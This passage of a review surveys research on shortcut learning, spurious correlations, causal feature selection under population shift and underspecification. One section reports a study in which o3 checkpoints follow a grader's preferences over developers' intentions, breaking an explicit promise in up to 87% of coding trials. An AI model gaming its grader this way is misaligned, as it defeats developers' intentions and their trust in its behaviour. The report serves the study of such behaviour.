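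They extend the result to large models with a fixed random first layer, which behave like linear regression with a penalty that depends on the number of parameters. In the large networks that Sagawa's team studied, stronger regularisation instead lowered worst-group error, presumably because it limited memorising. Whether a penalty helps depends on which of these effects is larger.

### What a network has learned but does not use

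A network can compute the intended feature internally without using it in its predictions. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds, a data set of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They took a network already trained to classify ordinary photographs and trained it further on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. They then tested it on birds against land or water and on birds against plain grey.

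| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst-group accuracy with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network that had never seen an exception during this training classified the birds well once the backgrounds were removed, scoring close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. It had features for recognising birds, but its final predictions gave the background too much weight.

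The last layer of a network turns the features computed by earlier layers into a prediction by weighting and adding them. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced that layer with one trained on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group, and left the earlier layers unchanged. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy, weighted by how common the groups were in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA, so the original networks had been using information that helped on most images.

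The same researchers revisited the paired images of digits and vehicles, this time without pretraining. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a network given a new last layer classified the vehicles almost as well as one trained with the digits blacked out. When the digit always agreed with the label, the original network misclassified every mismatched pair in its worst group. With a new last layer, it could still classify the lower half of the image if that half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck. The networks' outputs therefore did show the extreme simplicity bias of the 2020 experiments, but in less extreme cases the networks still contained the information they were not using.

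*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) shows how much a network learns about the harder feature when the shortcut is perfectly consistent. The network had to label photographs as cars, trucks, cats or dogs. Each photograph came with a digit, and each digit appeared with only two of the labels, so a 1 always came with a car or a cat. The digit ruled out half the labels, and the network only had to tell a vehicle from an animal to choose between the remaining two.

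When Du combined digits and photographs freely at test time, only 49.2% of the network's predictions were right. It labeled 99% of the dogs paired with a 1 as cats, but it distinguished vehicles from animals 96.8% of the time. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy to 68.1%, compared with 87.8% for a network trained on the photographs alone. The network had learned from the photographs roughly what it needed to remove the error that the digits left, which fits the account of gradient descent above.

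Last-layer retraining has also had only partial success on more realistic data. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied it to medical data and found that it could improve worst-group accuracy but left the models susceptible to shortcuts. Even where retraining works, it shows that the earlier layers carry information about the intended feature, not that the original network relied on that feature. The new layer learns which feature to use from the balanced examples, and whoever collects them has to know that feature already.

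### What varied data and pretraining change

In Waterbirds, raising the share of exceptions from zero to 5% nearly doubled worst-group accuracy, although the network still relied on backgrounds. The composition of the data can matter more than its quantity. Fazla and Hashemi selected a tenth of the Waterbirds training images and trained a network on them in the ordinary way. This improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33% over standard training.

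They made the selection without labels for the backgrounds. First they trained one network to exaggerate the shortcut by giving more weight to the examples it already fit easily. Then they trained another to learn what the first had missed. They used the two networks' losses to estimate separately how hard each image's background and bird were to learn, and used these estimates to choose a varied subset.

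Varied data has more effect when developers use it to train the whole network than when they use it to retrain only the last layer. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, tend to classify by texture, so they may mistake a hairless cat for an elephant. On images whose shape and texture indicated different classes, one such network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko's team raised this rate to 34.0% by retraining the network's last layer on images with their original textures removed. A network trained from the start on those images reached 81.4%.

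Pretraining, which means first training a model on broad data, can supply features that the later task would not have forced it to learn, but it does not reliably remove shortcuts. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained language models that are small by current standards, on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A model could use negation words as a shortcut, for example, because they are more common in contradictions.

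The researchers had a language model edit sentences to remove such a cue while preserving the relation between them, then checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. This confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten candidate cues and RoBERTa on six. Some cues for contradiction that BERT used had no effect on RoBERTa. On a sentiment task, the same procedure found no cue that the models relied on. BERT and RoBERTa differ in more than their pretraining, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of pretraining, but it shows that two models trained on the same task data can depend on different features.

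### Training by reward for correct answers

Developers of language models often add a stage of training in which the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program rewards it if the answer is correct. Like a prediction loss, this reward does not measure how the model reached the answer. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, examined whether such training still makes answers depend on the reasoning.

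Researchers replaced a model's written reasoning with random reasoning, without changing the question, and measured the fall in accuracy as a share of the largest possible fall. For DeepSeek-R1 on multiplication problems, accuracy fell from 99% to 65.2%, which is 34.1% of the largest possible fall. In a separate test, they added a false hint to the question, such as "I think the answer is w", where w was wrong. They counted a task as showing the ideal pattern if the reasoning had a statistically significant effect on the answer and the hint did not. They also inserted irrelevant numbers into mathematics problems and measured the relative loss of accuracy.

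In one run, Fu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions. Over 2,000 steps, the number of tasks with the ideal pattern rose from one to four out of six. The accuracy lost to irrelevant numbers fell from 39% to around 17%. But average dependence on the written reasoning fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7%. The count of ideal tasks rose because false hints stopped having a detectable effect on three tasks, though their effect on addition problems grew.

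A second run started from a version of the model that had not been trained to follow instructions, and both measures improved. Averaged over the six tasks, dependence on the reasoning rose from 41% to 65%, and the effect of false hints fell from 56% to 15%. But the number of tasks with the ideal pattern went from zero to one, back to zero and then to two, because the count depends on which effects happen to pass a significance threshold.

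Fu and colleagues pooled the checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from both runs. Checkpoints with larger gains in the number of ideal tasks tended to have larger reductions in the harm done by irrelevant numbers (correlation −0.68, p = 0.065). This is limited evidence that one change caused the other. The p-value matches a sample of eight checkpoints, which would include the two starting points, where both changes are zero by definition. Checkpoints from the same run are also not independent, and almost any two things that improve steadily during training will be correlated. Showing a causal link would require changing one of the two while keeping the rest of the training the same.

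Their comparison of two training methods is more informative. They trained two copies of the same model on the same data, one by reward and the other by distillation, which teaches a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions. The distilled model did better on the original mathematics problems, but the reward-trained model did better when the problems contained irrelevant numbers. This was a single comparison between small models, but it shows that the model with higher accuracy on the original problems can be more easily distracted.

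Reward training also creates a possible shortcut, in which a model follows the grader, the program that scores its outputs, instead of the developers' intentions. The grader usually rewards what the developers intend, so a model can score equally well by following either. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents stated the reverse.

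The copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. At a late checkpoint, the copy trained on documents about a grader that rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. At an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The researchers also taught copies conflicting preferences about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more on average, though the trend varied between evaluations.

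The difference between two copies of one checkpoint is good evidence that what a model has learned about the grader affects its behavior. Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party. The increase over training is less certain, because it comes from a single training run and the promise-breaking test compared only two checkpoints.

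More varied training data may not remove the shortcut of anticipating the grader. In Waterbirds, a network that relies on the background makes mistakes on the exceptions, such as waterbirds pictured on land, and training can correct them. A model that correctly anticipates the grader earns a high reward on every kind of example, so training has no errors to correct. When the grader's judgement differs from what the developers intended, the model earns more reward by following the grader.

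## Do predictors built on causes hold up better in new populations?

Models trained the ordinary way often rely on shortcuts, so some researchers have tried restricting models to features that cause the target. They expect the way causes produce the target to stay the same when the hospital, region or year changes. Under certain conditions, this restriction provably minimizes the worst-case error across such changes. But in the largest test on real data, models restricted to causes did no better than models that used every feature, and often did worse.

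### The worst-case guarantee

Suppose the target is Y = f(C) + ε, where C contains all of its direct causes and ε is noise that is independent of them. X stands for every other available feature. Populations can differ in any way that leaves f and the distribution of ε unchanged. Zuo and Wang give the following result, which they credit to Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2018):

f ∈ argmin_h sup_P E_P[(Y − h(C, X))²]

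Here, sup_P gives the error of the predictor h in the population P where h does worst. No predictor, even one that can use every feature, has a smaller worst-case error than f, which uses only the causes.

In the proof, the causal predictor misses Y by exactly ε, so its error equals the variance of ε in every population. In one of the permitted populations, someone sets all the features in X by hand. There, X adds no information about Y once C is known, so no predictor can have an error below the variance of ε. In the earlier linear example, setting the effect X2 to a constant k gives the predictor that uses both features an error of 1.64 + 0.64k², compared with 1.0 for the predictor that uses only the cause. Because k can be any number, the worst-case error of the two-feature predictor has no upper limit.

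This guarantee does not imply that the causal predictor will be the most accurate one in the population where a developer actually uses it. It also requires every direct cause to be among the model's features. If the developer has measured some causes, C_S, but not others, U, the model can only learn an average over U:

P(Y | C_S) = Σ_u P(Y | C_S, U = u) · P(U = u | C_S)

The first factor stays the same across populations, but the second can change. Suppose a model predicts lung disease from smoking and has no record of air pollution. If it was trained in a clean town, it will underestimate the risk for smokers in a polluted city, even if smoke and pollution damage lungs in the same way in both places.

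### Finding causes by comparing populations

The theorem is useful only to someone who knows which features are causes. Two well-known methods try to learn this from data by looking for relationships that hold across several training populations.

Peters and colleagues introduced invariant causal prediction in 2016. The method tests whether each subset of the features has the same relationship to the target in all the training populations. It outputs only the features that appear in every subset that passed. Kostin and colleagues explain that under suitable conditions every feature in the output is a direct cause, and that the output includes all the direct causes if the populations vary enough. In practice the output is often empty or contains only a few of the causes, because the populations are too similar or a hidden variable influences both the target and its causes.

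A predictor that uses only some of the causes can do badly in a new population. In Kostin and colleagues' simplified model of skin cancer, the target is the sum of two causes, X1 and X2, plus some noise, and there are also two symptoms. If the two training populations differ only in the average of X1, the eight subsets of these four variables that contain X1 pass the test and the other eight fail, so the method outputs X1 alone. X1 is a cause, but a predictor that uses only X1 has an error of 2 + t² in a population where the average of X2 has shifted by t. A predictor that uses both causes would still have an error of 1.

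Arjovsky and colleagues proposed the second method in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Instead of choosing among given features, it learns a representation Φ, a function that turns the raw input into new features, and a final predictor w that uses them. With R_e for the error in training population e, the objective is:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, such that w minimises R_e(w∘Φ) for every e

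The constraint requires one final predictor to be the best possible in every training population. In that paper's example, the best weight on the effect differs between the two training populations, so no single weighting of cause and effect is best in both. A representation that keeps only the cause satisfies the constraint, because the best weight on the cause alone is 1 in both populations.

Searching for a solution to this problem directly is hard, so the method replaces the constraint with a penalty:

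minimise Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ·‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖²] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1

Φ now produces the prediction itself. The penalty measures how fast the error in population e would change if one scaled all the predictions up or down slightly, and it is zero when no small rescaling would help. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training for accuracy. The method can also be equivalent to ordinary training when the training populations are too alike. In the skin-cancer model, Kostin and colleagues find that invariant risk minimisation selects the predictor that uses all four features, because it is already the best one in both training populations. That predictor's error grows without limit if one of the symptoms later shifts.

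### Sixteen tasks with real populations

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested causal features on 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task came with at least one population for training and another for testing. Using published research, government sources and a medical practitioner's advice, they compared up to four sets of features per task:

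- Causal features almost certainly affect the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects them.
- Arguably causal features include all of these, plus features that plausibly affect the target or that both affect it and respond to it.
- Effects of the target, which they identified in five tasks, almost certainly respond to it and are unlikely to influence it.
- The full set contains every available feature.

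The diabetes task used a US health survey with about 1.4 million responses. The models learned from white respondents and then predicted diagnoses for respondents of other races. Nastl and Hardt classed sex, education, marital status and having smoked at least 100 cigarettes as causal. They classed diet, alcohol, exercise and body weight as arguably causal. Body weight was in this group because obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also make people gain weight. They counted high blood pressure, heart disease and stroke among the effects of diabetes, along with health insurance, since the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get insured.

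For each set of features, they trained boosted trees, several kinds of neural network and other methods, with 50 settings for each. They chose among the settings using only held-out data from the training population, as a developer without data from the new population would have to. The main comparison used about 42,000 models.

In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training population and the new one, allowing for statistical error. Models with the arguably causal features were also more accurate than models with the causal features in all 16. The table gives approximate accuracy ranges for three tasks. Each range covers the best models from all the feature sets and a baseline that always guesses the more common answer.

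| Task | Difference between populations | Features: causal / arguably causal / all | Accuracy in training population | Accuracy in new population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes diagnosis | Race | 4 / 17 / 25 | 87.2–87.8% | 82.5–83.5% |
| Unemployment | Education | 11 / 21 / 26 | 96.6–97.4% | 95–96% |
| Income above $56,000 | US region | 4 / 15 / 23 | 70–80% | 60–80% |

The advantage varied greatly between tasks. In the diabetes task, most respondents do not have the disease, so always guessing "no" is nearly as accurate as the best model, and the choice of features can change accuracy by only about one percentage point. In the income task, the choice of features matters much more. In seven of the 16 tasks, the models trained on causal features did little more than guess the more common answer. Nastl and Hardt report that their findings also held for balanced accuracy, which gives both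 answers equal weight, so the results do not depend on how common each answer is.

A smaller drop in accuracy in a new population could make a less accurate model the safer choice, but models with causal features had a smaller drop than models with all features in only one task. That task was predicting deaths in hospital, where the models achieved the smaller drop by guessing the more common answer. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less with all features than with causal ones. In 15 tasks, the drop for all features was indistinguishable from the drop for arguably causal ones.

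Adding features that are effects of the target to the causal or arguably causal features also raised accuracy in the new population in all five tasks. On their own, though, the effects predicted no better than the baseline in the training population, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new one.

Eight tasks had enough training populations to test invariant risk minimisation and four other methods based on causal theory. None of the five ever beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features, though they usually beat those trained on the causal features alone. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found features much like their own selections, or may have predicted poorly. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in only one of the six tasks where they could run it. Two other algorithms, which infer causes from patterns of statistical independence,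 both identified high blood pressure as the cause of diabetes, although Nastl and Hardt class it as an effect.

As Nastl and Hardt recount, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) had already found that no method designed for new populations consistently beat ordinary training on images, and Gardner and colleagues (2023) found much the same for tabular data. Those results don't show whether the methods failed to identify the causes or whether using the causes doesn't improve prediction. Nastl and Hardt's study separates these explanations better because they sorted the features by hand instead of relying on an algorithm to find the causes.

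They also checked whether a few sorting mistakes could explain the result. In 14 tasks, they trained models on 500 random subsets of the features and looked for any subset that clearly beat the full set in the new population. They found some in only one task, predicting whether students at other schools would answer a question correctly. All the winning subsets left out the skill that the question tested. That skill almost certainly affects whether a student answers correctly, so leaving out a cause improved the predictions. The schools used for training and testing differ greatly in how often each skill comes up.

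### Did the tasks meet the theorem's conditions?

Nastl and Hardt argue that the theorem's conditions rarely hold in data of this kind, but they do not claim to have refuted the theorem itself. They accept that their causal sets are approximations and that hidden variables may confound the relationships. They also question whether causal relationships are as stable as the theory assumes. For example, smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California. In their simulations, the causal features did better only when the shift was strong and affected nothing but the effects of the target.

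The narrower causal sets are a poor match for the theorem because they leave out so many likely causes. For income, the set contains only age, sex, race and place of birth, while education, occupation and working hours are classed as arguably causal. For the two intensive care tasks, it contains five of the 7,491 features: age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. The arguably causal sets are a fairer test. Models trained on all features still matched or beat models trained on those sets in every task, and the similar drops in accuracy give little sign that the additional features made the models fragile.

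Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the result was due to the data sets. They looked at three tasks in which the full feature set had some of its largest advantages. For each feature, they used Nastl and Hardt's published measurements of how much its relationship to the target differed between populations. Many of the features with the largest differences were ones that Nastl and Hardt had called causal or arguably causal, including race and place of birth in the income task, and age and poor vision in a task about public health insurance. Many of the other features had relationships that barely changed, so a model that used every feature could draw on stable ones that the causal models lacked.

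Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either mislabelled some features or missed some confounders. But one cause's relationship to the target can also shift because a different cause changes. In the skin-cancer model, moving the average of X2 changes the average target for people with a given X1, even though the process producing the target stays the same and both causes are in the data. A shift measured one feature at a time therefore does not show that someone mislabelled that feature.

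They also criticise Nastl and Hardt for not checking whether the causal features were stable before using them. With such a check, the study would have tested whether stable features carry over to new populations, rather than whether causes do. The check would also require labelled data from the new population, which a developer often lacks.

Machlanski and colleagues then simulate a case in which causal features win. The target is y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise, where x is the causal feature, r contains the non-causal features and the noise has variance 1. In training, s = 1. The model with all features does better if s stays at 1, and the model with only x does better if s becomes −1. If x and r are independent with mean zero, and B is the variance that b·r contributes, the errors in the new population are:

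- with all features, 1 + (1 − s)²·B
- with x only, 1 + s²·B

The two are equal at s = 1/2, so using only x becomes better once the other features keep less than half of their original influence on the target. But the simulation fits the theorem badly. In the equation as written, r helps to produce y, so it acts as a cause, and reversing s changes the process that must stay fixed for the theorem to apply. The simulation demonstrates the value of leaving out features whose relationship to the target reverses, whether or not they are causes.

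The reply is more persuasive about causes missing from the data. A survey or hospital record seldom includes everything that affects the target, and recording errors can make even the causes it includes poor predictors. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute the success of ordinary training to shifts in hidden confounders, unmeasured variables that influence both the features and the target. They prove that when these variables shift, a model needs to learn relationships specific to each population, not only those that stay the same. They also find that features that stand in for the hidden variables reduce the problem.

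Nastl and Hardt's results fit this explanation. They removed non-causal features one at a time, and removing some of them significantly reduced accuracy in the new population. In the income prediction task, these included health insurance through an employer, which they describe as a sign of a person's economic and social circumstances. In the high blood pressure task, they included the state a person lived in, which carried information about socio-economic status. The evidence is indirect, because nobody measured the hidden variables in these tasks.

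Nastl and Hardt also offer a simpler explanation. Suppose two populations contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome in both. The most accurate classifier for one population is then also the most accurate for the other, even if it uses effects of the target. A developer should therefore approximate that classifier as closely as possible, and leaving out informative features makes the approximation worse.

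They point to pneumonia as a case where causal modelling might help. In the 1990s, researchers trained models on hospital patients to find those at low risk of dying, who could safely stay at home. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, and the treatment there brought their death rate below that of other patients. A model trained on these records would rate asthma as a sign of low risk, but sending those patients home would take away the treatment that had kept them alive. The shift here results from acting on the predictions. The 16 tasks compare groups defined by attributes such as race, region, school or type of insurance, so they give no evidence about what happens when people change how they treat cases based on a model's predictions.

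### What a few labelled examples can settle

A developer can often collect a few examples with known answers from the population that matters, instead of guarding against every possible population. Kostin and colleagues (2026) analyse how much causal knowledge helps in that case. In their setting, the developer has plenty of data from an old population, n labelled examples from a new one, and several candidate sets of features that might have a stable relationship to the target. The developer trains a linear predictor on the old data for each set, then uses the new examples to choose among the predictors.

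The procedure splits the new examples in half. It trains a predictor from scratch on one half and discards every candidate that differs too much from that predictor. If no candidates remain, it outputs the newly trained predictor, which prevents poor candidates from doing harm. Otherwise, it uses the other half to combine the remaining candidates into one predictor and discards those that differ too much from the combination. It repeats this until there are none left to discard.

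Kostin and colleagues prove that this works if the best candidate is close to optimal and every other candidate's error exceeds the best one's by more than roughly log(M)/n, where M is the number of candidates. They assume that the old data are plentiful and that the features have not shifted too far. They also prove that when two candidates' errors differ by Δ, no method can reliably get within Δ/8 of the best achievable error with fewer than about 1/Δ new examples. They leave open whether having more candidates requires more examples, as the log(M) term would imply.

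Larger shifts make it easier to choose between the predictors. In the skin-cancer model, when both causes and one symptom shift by t, the predictor that leaves out the shifted symptom keeps its error of 1/2, while the one that uses everything has an error of 1/3 + t²/9. Using everything is better until t reaches about 1.22. The errors differ by only 0.02 at t = 1.3 and by 0.83 at t = 3. Telling the predictors apart therefore takes about 40 times as many examples at t = 1.3, but choosing the wrong one adds only about 1/40 as much error.

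Causal knowledge reduces the number of candidates. Someone who knows the causal graph of the skin-cancer model and which features have shifted has only those two predictors to compare. Someone who knows neither has to consider all 16 subsets of the four features, which makes log(M) four times as large. The difference required also depends on how the predictor is chosen. Picking whichever candidate does best on the new examples can require a difference of order 1/√n instead of 1/n. With 100 examples, that is 0.1 rather than 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

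These proofs apply to any collection of predictors trained on different sets of features, whether or not the predictors are causal. The procedure chooses among them by their error in the new population, so in the skin-cancer model it may well choose one that uses a symptom.

### Judging reliance on causes from accuracy

High accuracy in a new population is weak evidence that a model relies on causes. In Nastl and Hardt's five tasks with known effects of the target, using those effects made predictions in the new population more accurate. A model restricted to causes could therefore have been less accurate there than one that also used effects.

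A fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret. In the diabetes task, the baseline that always answers "no" was 4.7 percentage points less accurate in the new population because diabetes was more common there. The baseline uses no features, so it cannot have relied on an unstable one. A model that uses only true causes can also lose accuracy if an unmeasured cause changes.

Comparing populations reveals more when only one relationship differs between them. If fever no longer accompanies infection in one group, and a model's predictions become much worse there, the model was probably using fever. If the predictions stay accurate, the model probably doesn't need fever, but it may still depend on another effect of infection that hasn't changed. Ruling out every such effect would require populations in which each one had changed. Richens and Everitt's theorem about adaptive agents assumes good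 performance across a similarly wide range of changes.

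## What does accuracy on held-out data leave undecided?

As with the stars and moons, several rules can fit the same data equally well. Suppose a developer wants a model to tell large digits (5 to 9) from small ones (0 to 4), but in every available image the large digits are red and the small ones are green. Shape is the intended feature, but colour works equally well, and so do two combinations of them. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, set out the four rules:

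| Answer "large" if | Small green digit | Large red digit | Small red digit | Large green digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the shape is large | small | large | small | large |
| the ink is red | small | large | large | small |
| both are true | small | large | small | small |
| either is true | small | large | large | large |

The data contain only small green digits and large red ones, so all four rules score 100% on held-out images of the same kind, however many there are. Two edits can show which of these rules a model uses. If someone recolours a large red digit green and the model still outputs "large", it is using either the shape rule or the last rule. Recolouring a small green digit red then distinguishes between those two.

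The developer cannot tell from the images which rule produced the labels. After training, the model's perfect score on such images also leaves open which rule the model uses.

### Why more observation does not settle interventions

Bareinboim and colleagues construct a medical example of the first problem. In one world, separate coin flips decide whether a patient takes a treatment and whether she recovers, so the treatment does nothing. The other world has four equally common kinds of patient. Two kinds always recover, but only one of them takes the treatment. A third kind takes it and never recovers. The fourth would recover only with the treatment, but never takes it.

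In both worlds, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. If doctors treated everyone, the recovery rate would stay at 50% in the first world and rise to 75% in the second. Observing more patients would never reveal which of the two worlds the patients are in.

Their causal hierarchy theorem generalises the example to all structural causal models with the same observed variables. In almost all of these models, the answers to one kind of question (association or intervention) don't determine all the answers to the next kind up (intervention or counterfactual). The exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over all these models has zero probability of being one.

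Without further assumptions, observations never determine the results of all interventions, so the "almost" is unnecessary for the step from association to intervention. For any true model, Bareinboim and colleagues can build another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. If the observed variables depend on one another, the second model can have one hidden variable that determines them all, so that setting one by hand never changes another. If they are independent, the second model can include an influence that doesn't show up in the observations, like the treatment's effect above. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) reaches the same conclusion.

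The missing information can be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) describes a family of causal systems in which a fixed number of bits can encode the answers to all observational questions, but the number needed for questions about interventions grows with the square of the system's size. This is a worst case, and other systems may have a much smaller gap.

The theorem does not make causal inference impossible, as Bareinboim and colleagues point out, because researchers can add assumptions. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, give the three most common ones:

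- Ignorability: among people with the same measured features, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would respond to it.
- Positivity: people with any given features have some chance of getting each treatment.
- Stable treatment: one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, and there is only one version of each treatment.

Together, ignorability and positivity make the back-door formula valid. The medical example violates ignorability, because a patient's kind affects both whether she takes the treatment and how she responds. The coloured digits violate positivity, because no large digit is green. A developer can see from the data that green large digits are missing, but in practice cannot test ignorability. The theorem concerns passive observation, so whether it limits models trained on text is a separate question.

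### A minimum error for every learner

Khanzadeh and colleagues derive a lower bound, the observational floor, on how wrong a learner can be about interventions. Let V be the set of causal models that make no errors on the training data, and let R(P, P′) be the share of permitted interventions on which models P and P′ give different answers. The basic version of the theorem assumes that the variables are binary, the mechanisms are noiseless, the true model is in V, and the learner has only observational data.

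Take any two models P and P′ in V. Both fit the data, so the learner's output P̂ cannot depend on which of them is true. Disagreement obeys the triangle inequality:

R(P̂, P) + R(P̂, P′) ≥ R(P, P′)

At least one of the two errors on the left must therefore be half of R(P, P′) or more. This also holds on average if the learner makes random choices. Choosing the two models that disagree most gives the floor:

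worst-case expected error ≥ ½ · max R(P, P′)

The right-hand side depends only on which combinations of values occur in the data, so more examples lower it only if they contain new combinations. In the single-digit example, the shape and colour rules disagree on both recolourings, so R = 1 and the lower bound is one half. A learner that picked one of the four rules at random would have exactly this expected error.

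The floor describes the worst case among the rules that might determine the labels, so it does not predict how a particular learner will perform. A learner that always relied on shape would make no errors if shape determined the labels. The developer may know that shape does determine them, but the images alone cannot justify relying on it.

### Perfect scores on coloured digits

Khanzadeh and colleagues then trained ordinary image networks on a harder version of the task. Each image contained three handwritten digits from MNIST. The first digit was a pointer, and it selected the left digit if the pointer was small and the right digit if the pointer was large. The label indicated whether the selected digit was large. Digits were coloured on a scale from green to red, with small digits always near the green end and large ones near the red end.

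The researchers tested the networks on images in which they had recoloured one digit or swapped it for a digit of the other size. Networks trained on only 300 images had a held-out error of 0.0%, but their outputs differed from the shape-based label on 26.4% of the edited images. With 60,000 training images, the held-out error was still zero and the outputs differed from the label on 26.5% of the edited images.

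The shape rule and the colour rule disagree on 26.6% of these edits, so the networks had learned the colour rule almost exactly. That fits the earlier evidence that networks tend to learn the easier feature. The two rules agree on the other edits, for example because the edit changes a digit that the pointer did not select or leaves the digit's colour on the same side of the midpoint. The floor implies that any learner trained only on matching colours must be wrong on at least 13.3% of the edits in at least one of two worlds, the one where shape determines the label or the one where colour does.

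### Auditing a network with chosen edits

Edits can distinguish between rules that observations cannot, so Khanzadeh and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing which edits to make. An auditor starts with every candidate explanation of the network that fits its behaviour on ordinary images. The auditor finds the smallest edit for which two candidates predict different outputs, makes that edit, and discards every candidate that predicted the network's output wrongly. The auditor repeats this until the remaining candidates predict the same output for every edit up to a chosen size.

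If the true explanation was among the candidates at the start, no correct output can eliminate it. When the audit ends, all the remaining candidates therefore agree with the network on every edit up to that size, including edits nobody tried. The auditor can issue this guarantee, or certificate, without knowing which candidate is true.

They tested the procedure on networks that process each digit separately and summarise it in a single internal number. The auditor did not know how that number depended on shape and colour. For edits that changed the colours by up to half of the scale in total, an audit took an average of 13.6 edits per image, and each certificate covered about 212 possible edits. Allowing twice as much change, which also permitted swapping a digit, raised these figures to 37.6 and 757. When the true explanation was among the candidates, every certificate in all 1,728 runs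 was correct to within 0.05 in the network's output probability.

Each certificate applies to one image and one range of edits. It can be void if the candidate explanations did not include the true one, and the audit may not reveal this omission. In the main test, the true explanation was missing for 4% of the images because the auditor had estimated the possible internal values too narrowly from other digits. Of the certificates issued for those images, 12% were void.

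The researchers also built networks to make the audit fail. These had an internal number that appeared to represent the pointer, but the output depended on a separate pathway. When the auditor only edited images, the certificates correctly described how the outputs would change. But when the auditor could also overwrite the internal number, 97% of audits with the larger range ended in a void certificate. All the candidates shared the assumption that the number controlled the output, so the procedure never tested it.

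Trying interventions at random, whether or not the candidates disagree about them, can expose such mistakes. Twenty random interventions refuted 69% of the void certificates. If a certificate is wrong about 10% of the interventions it covers, an auditor needs to try about 30 at random for a 95% chance of finding an error.

### Underspecification

The networks trained on matching colours all learned the same unintended rule. In other cases, repeated training produces models that score alike on held-out data but behave differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. They distinguished this from a conflict between accuracy and the intended behaviour. The earlier linear example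 has such a conflict, because minimising error requires giving weight to an effect of the target, so the most accurate model cannot be the causal one. The coloured-digit task has no such conflict, because the intended rule is as accurate as any other.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" includes the example of an epidemic model that fits early case counts equally well with different settings, even though those settings produce very different forecasts. The researchers also built 1,000 genetic risk predictors and ranked them by accuracy, first in the original population and then in a new one. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.135.

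The problem also occurs in medical imaging. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) notes that just changing the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and other chance elements of training, can produce statistically significant differences between copies of one model. When its simulations add this variation to the usual statistical comparison, more evidence is needed to show that one model is better than another.

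Data from several sources can help distinguish causes from spurious features without intervening in the world. *From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check for trained models that uses data from at least three sources. The check replaces a feature's value with one from a reference source, measures how much the prediction changes, and compares the size of this change across the other sources. The paper proves that in certain linear settings the change is constant for causes and varies for spurious features.

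The proof requires the causes to have the same distribution in every source, so the check can wrongly flag a cause whose distribution shifts. For a linear model, the score is also the same whatever nonzero weight the model gives a feature. The check therefore classifies features mainly by how their values differ between sources, and gives little information about how heavily the model relies on each one.

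### Does better prediction give better causal estimates?

Accuracy can help answer causal questions once assumptions have settled which quantity to estimate. Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues tested this in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026) with TabPFN and Mitra, two networks that predict missing values in tables. The networks' developers trained them on large numbers of artificial data sets, and they can make predictions for a new table without further training.

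The researchers used these networks and more conventional methods to predict each person's probability of getting a treatment and their outcome with and without it. They then averaged the predicted differences in outcome and used the treatment probabilities to correct that average. Under suitable conditions, this kind of estimate approaches the true average effect as the data grow if either the predicted probabilities or the predicted outcomes become accurate.

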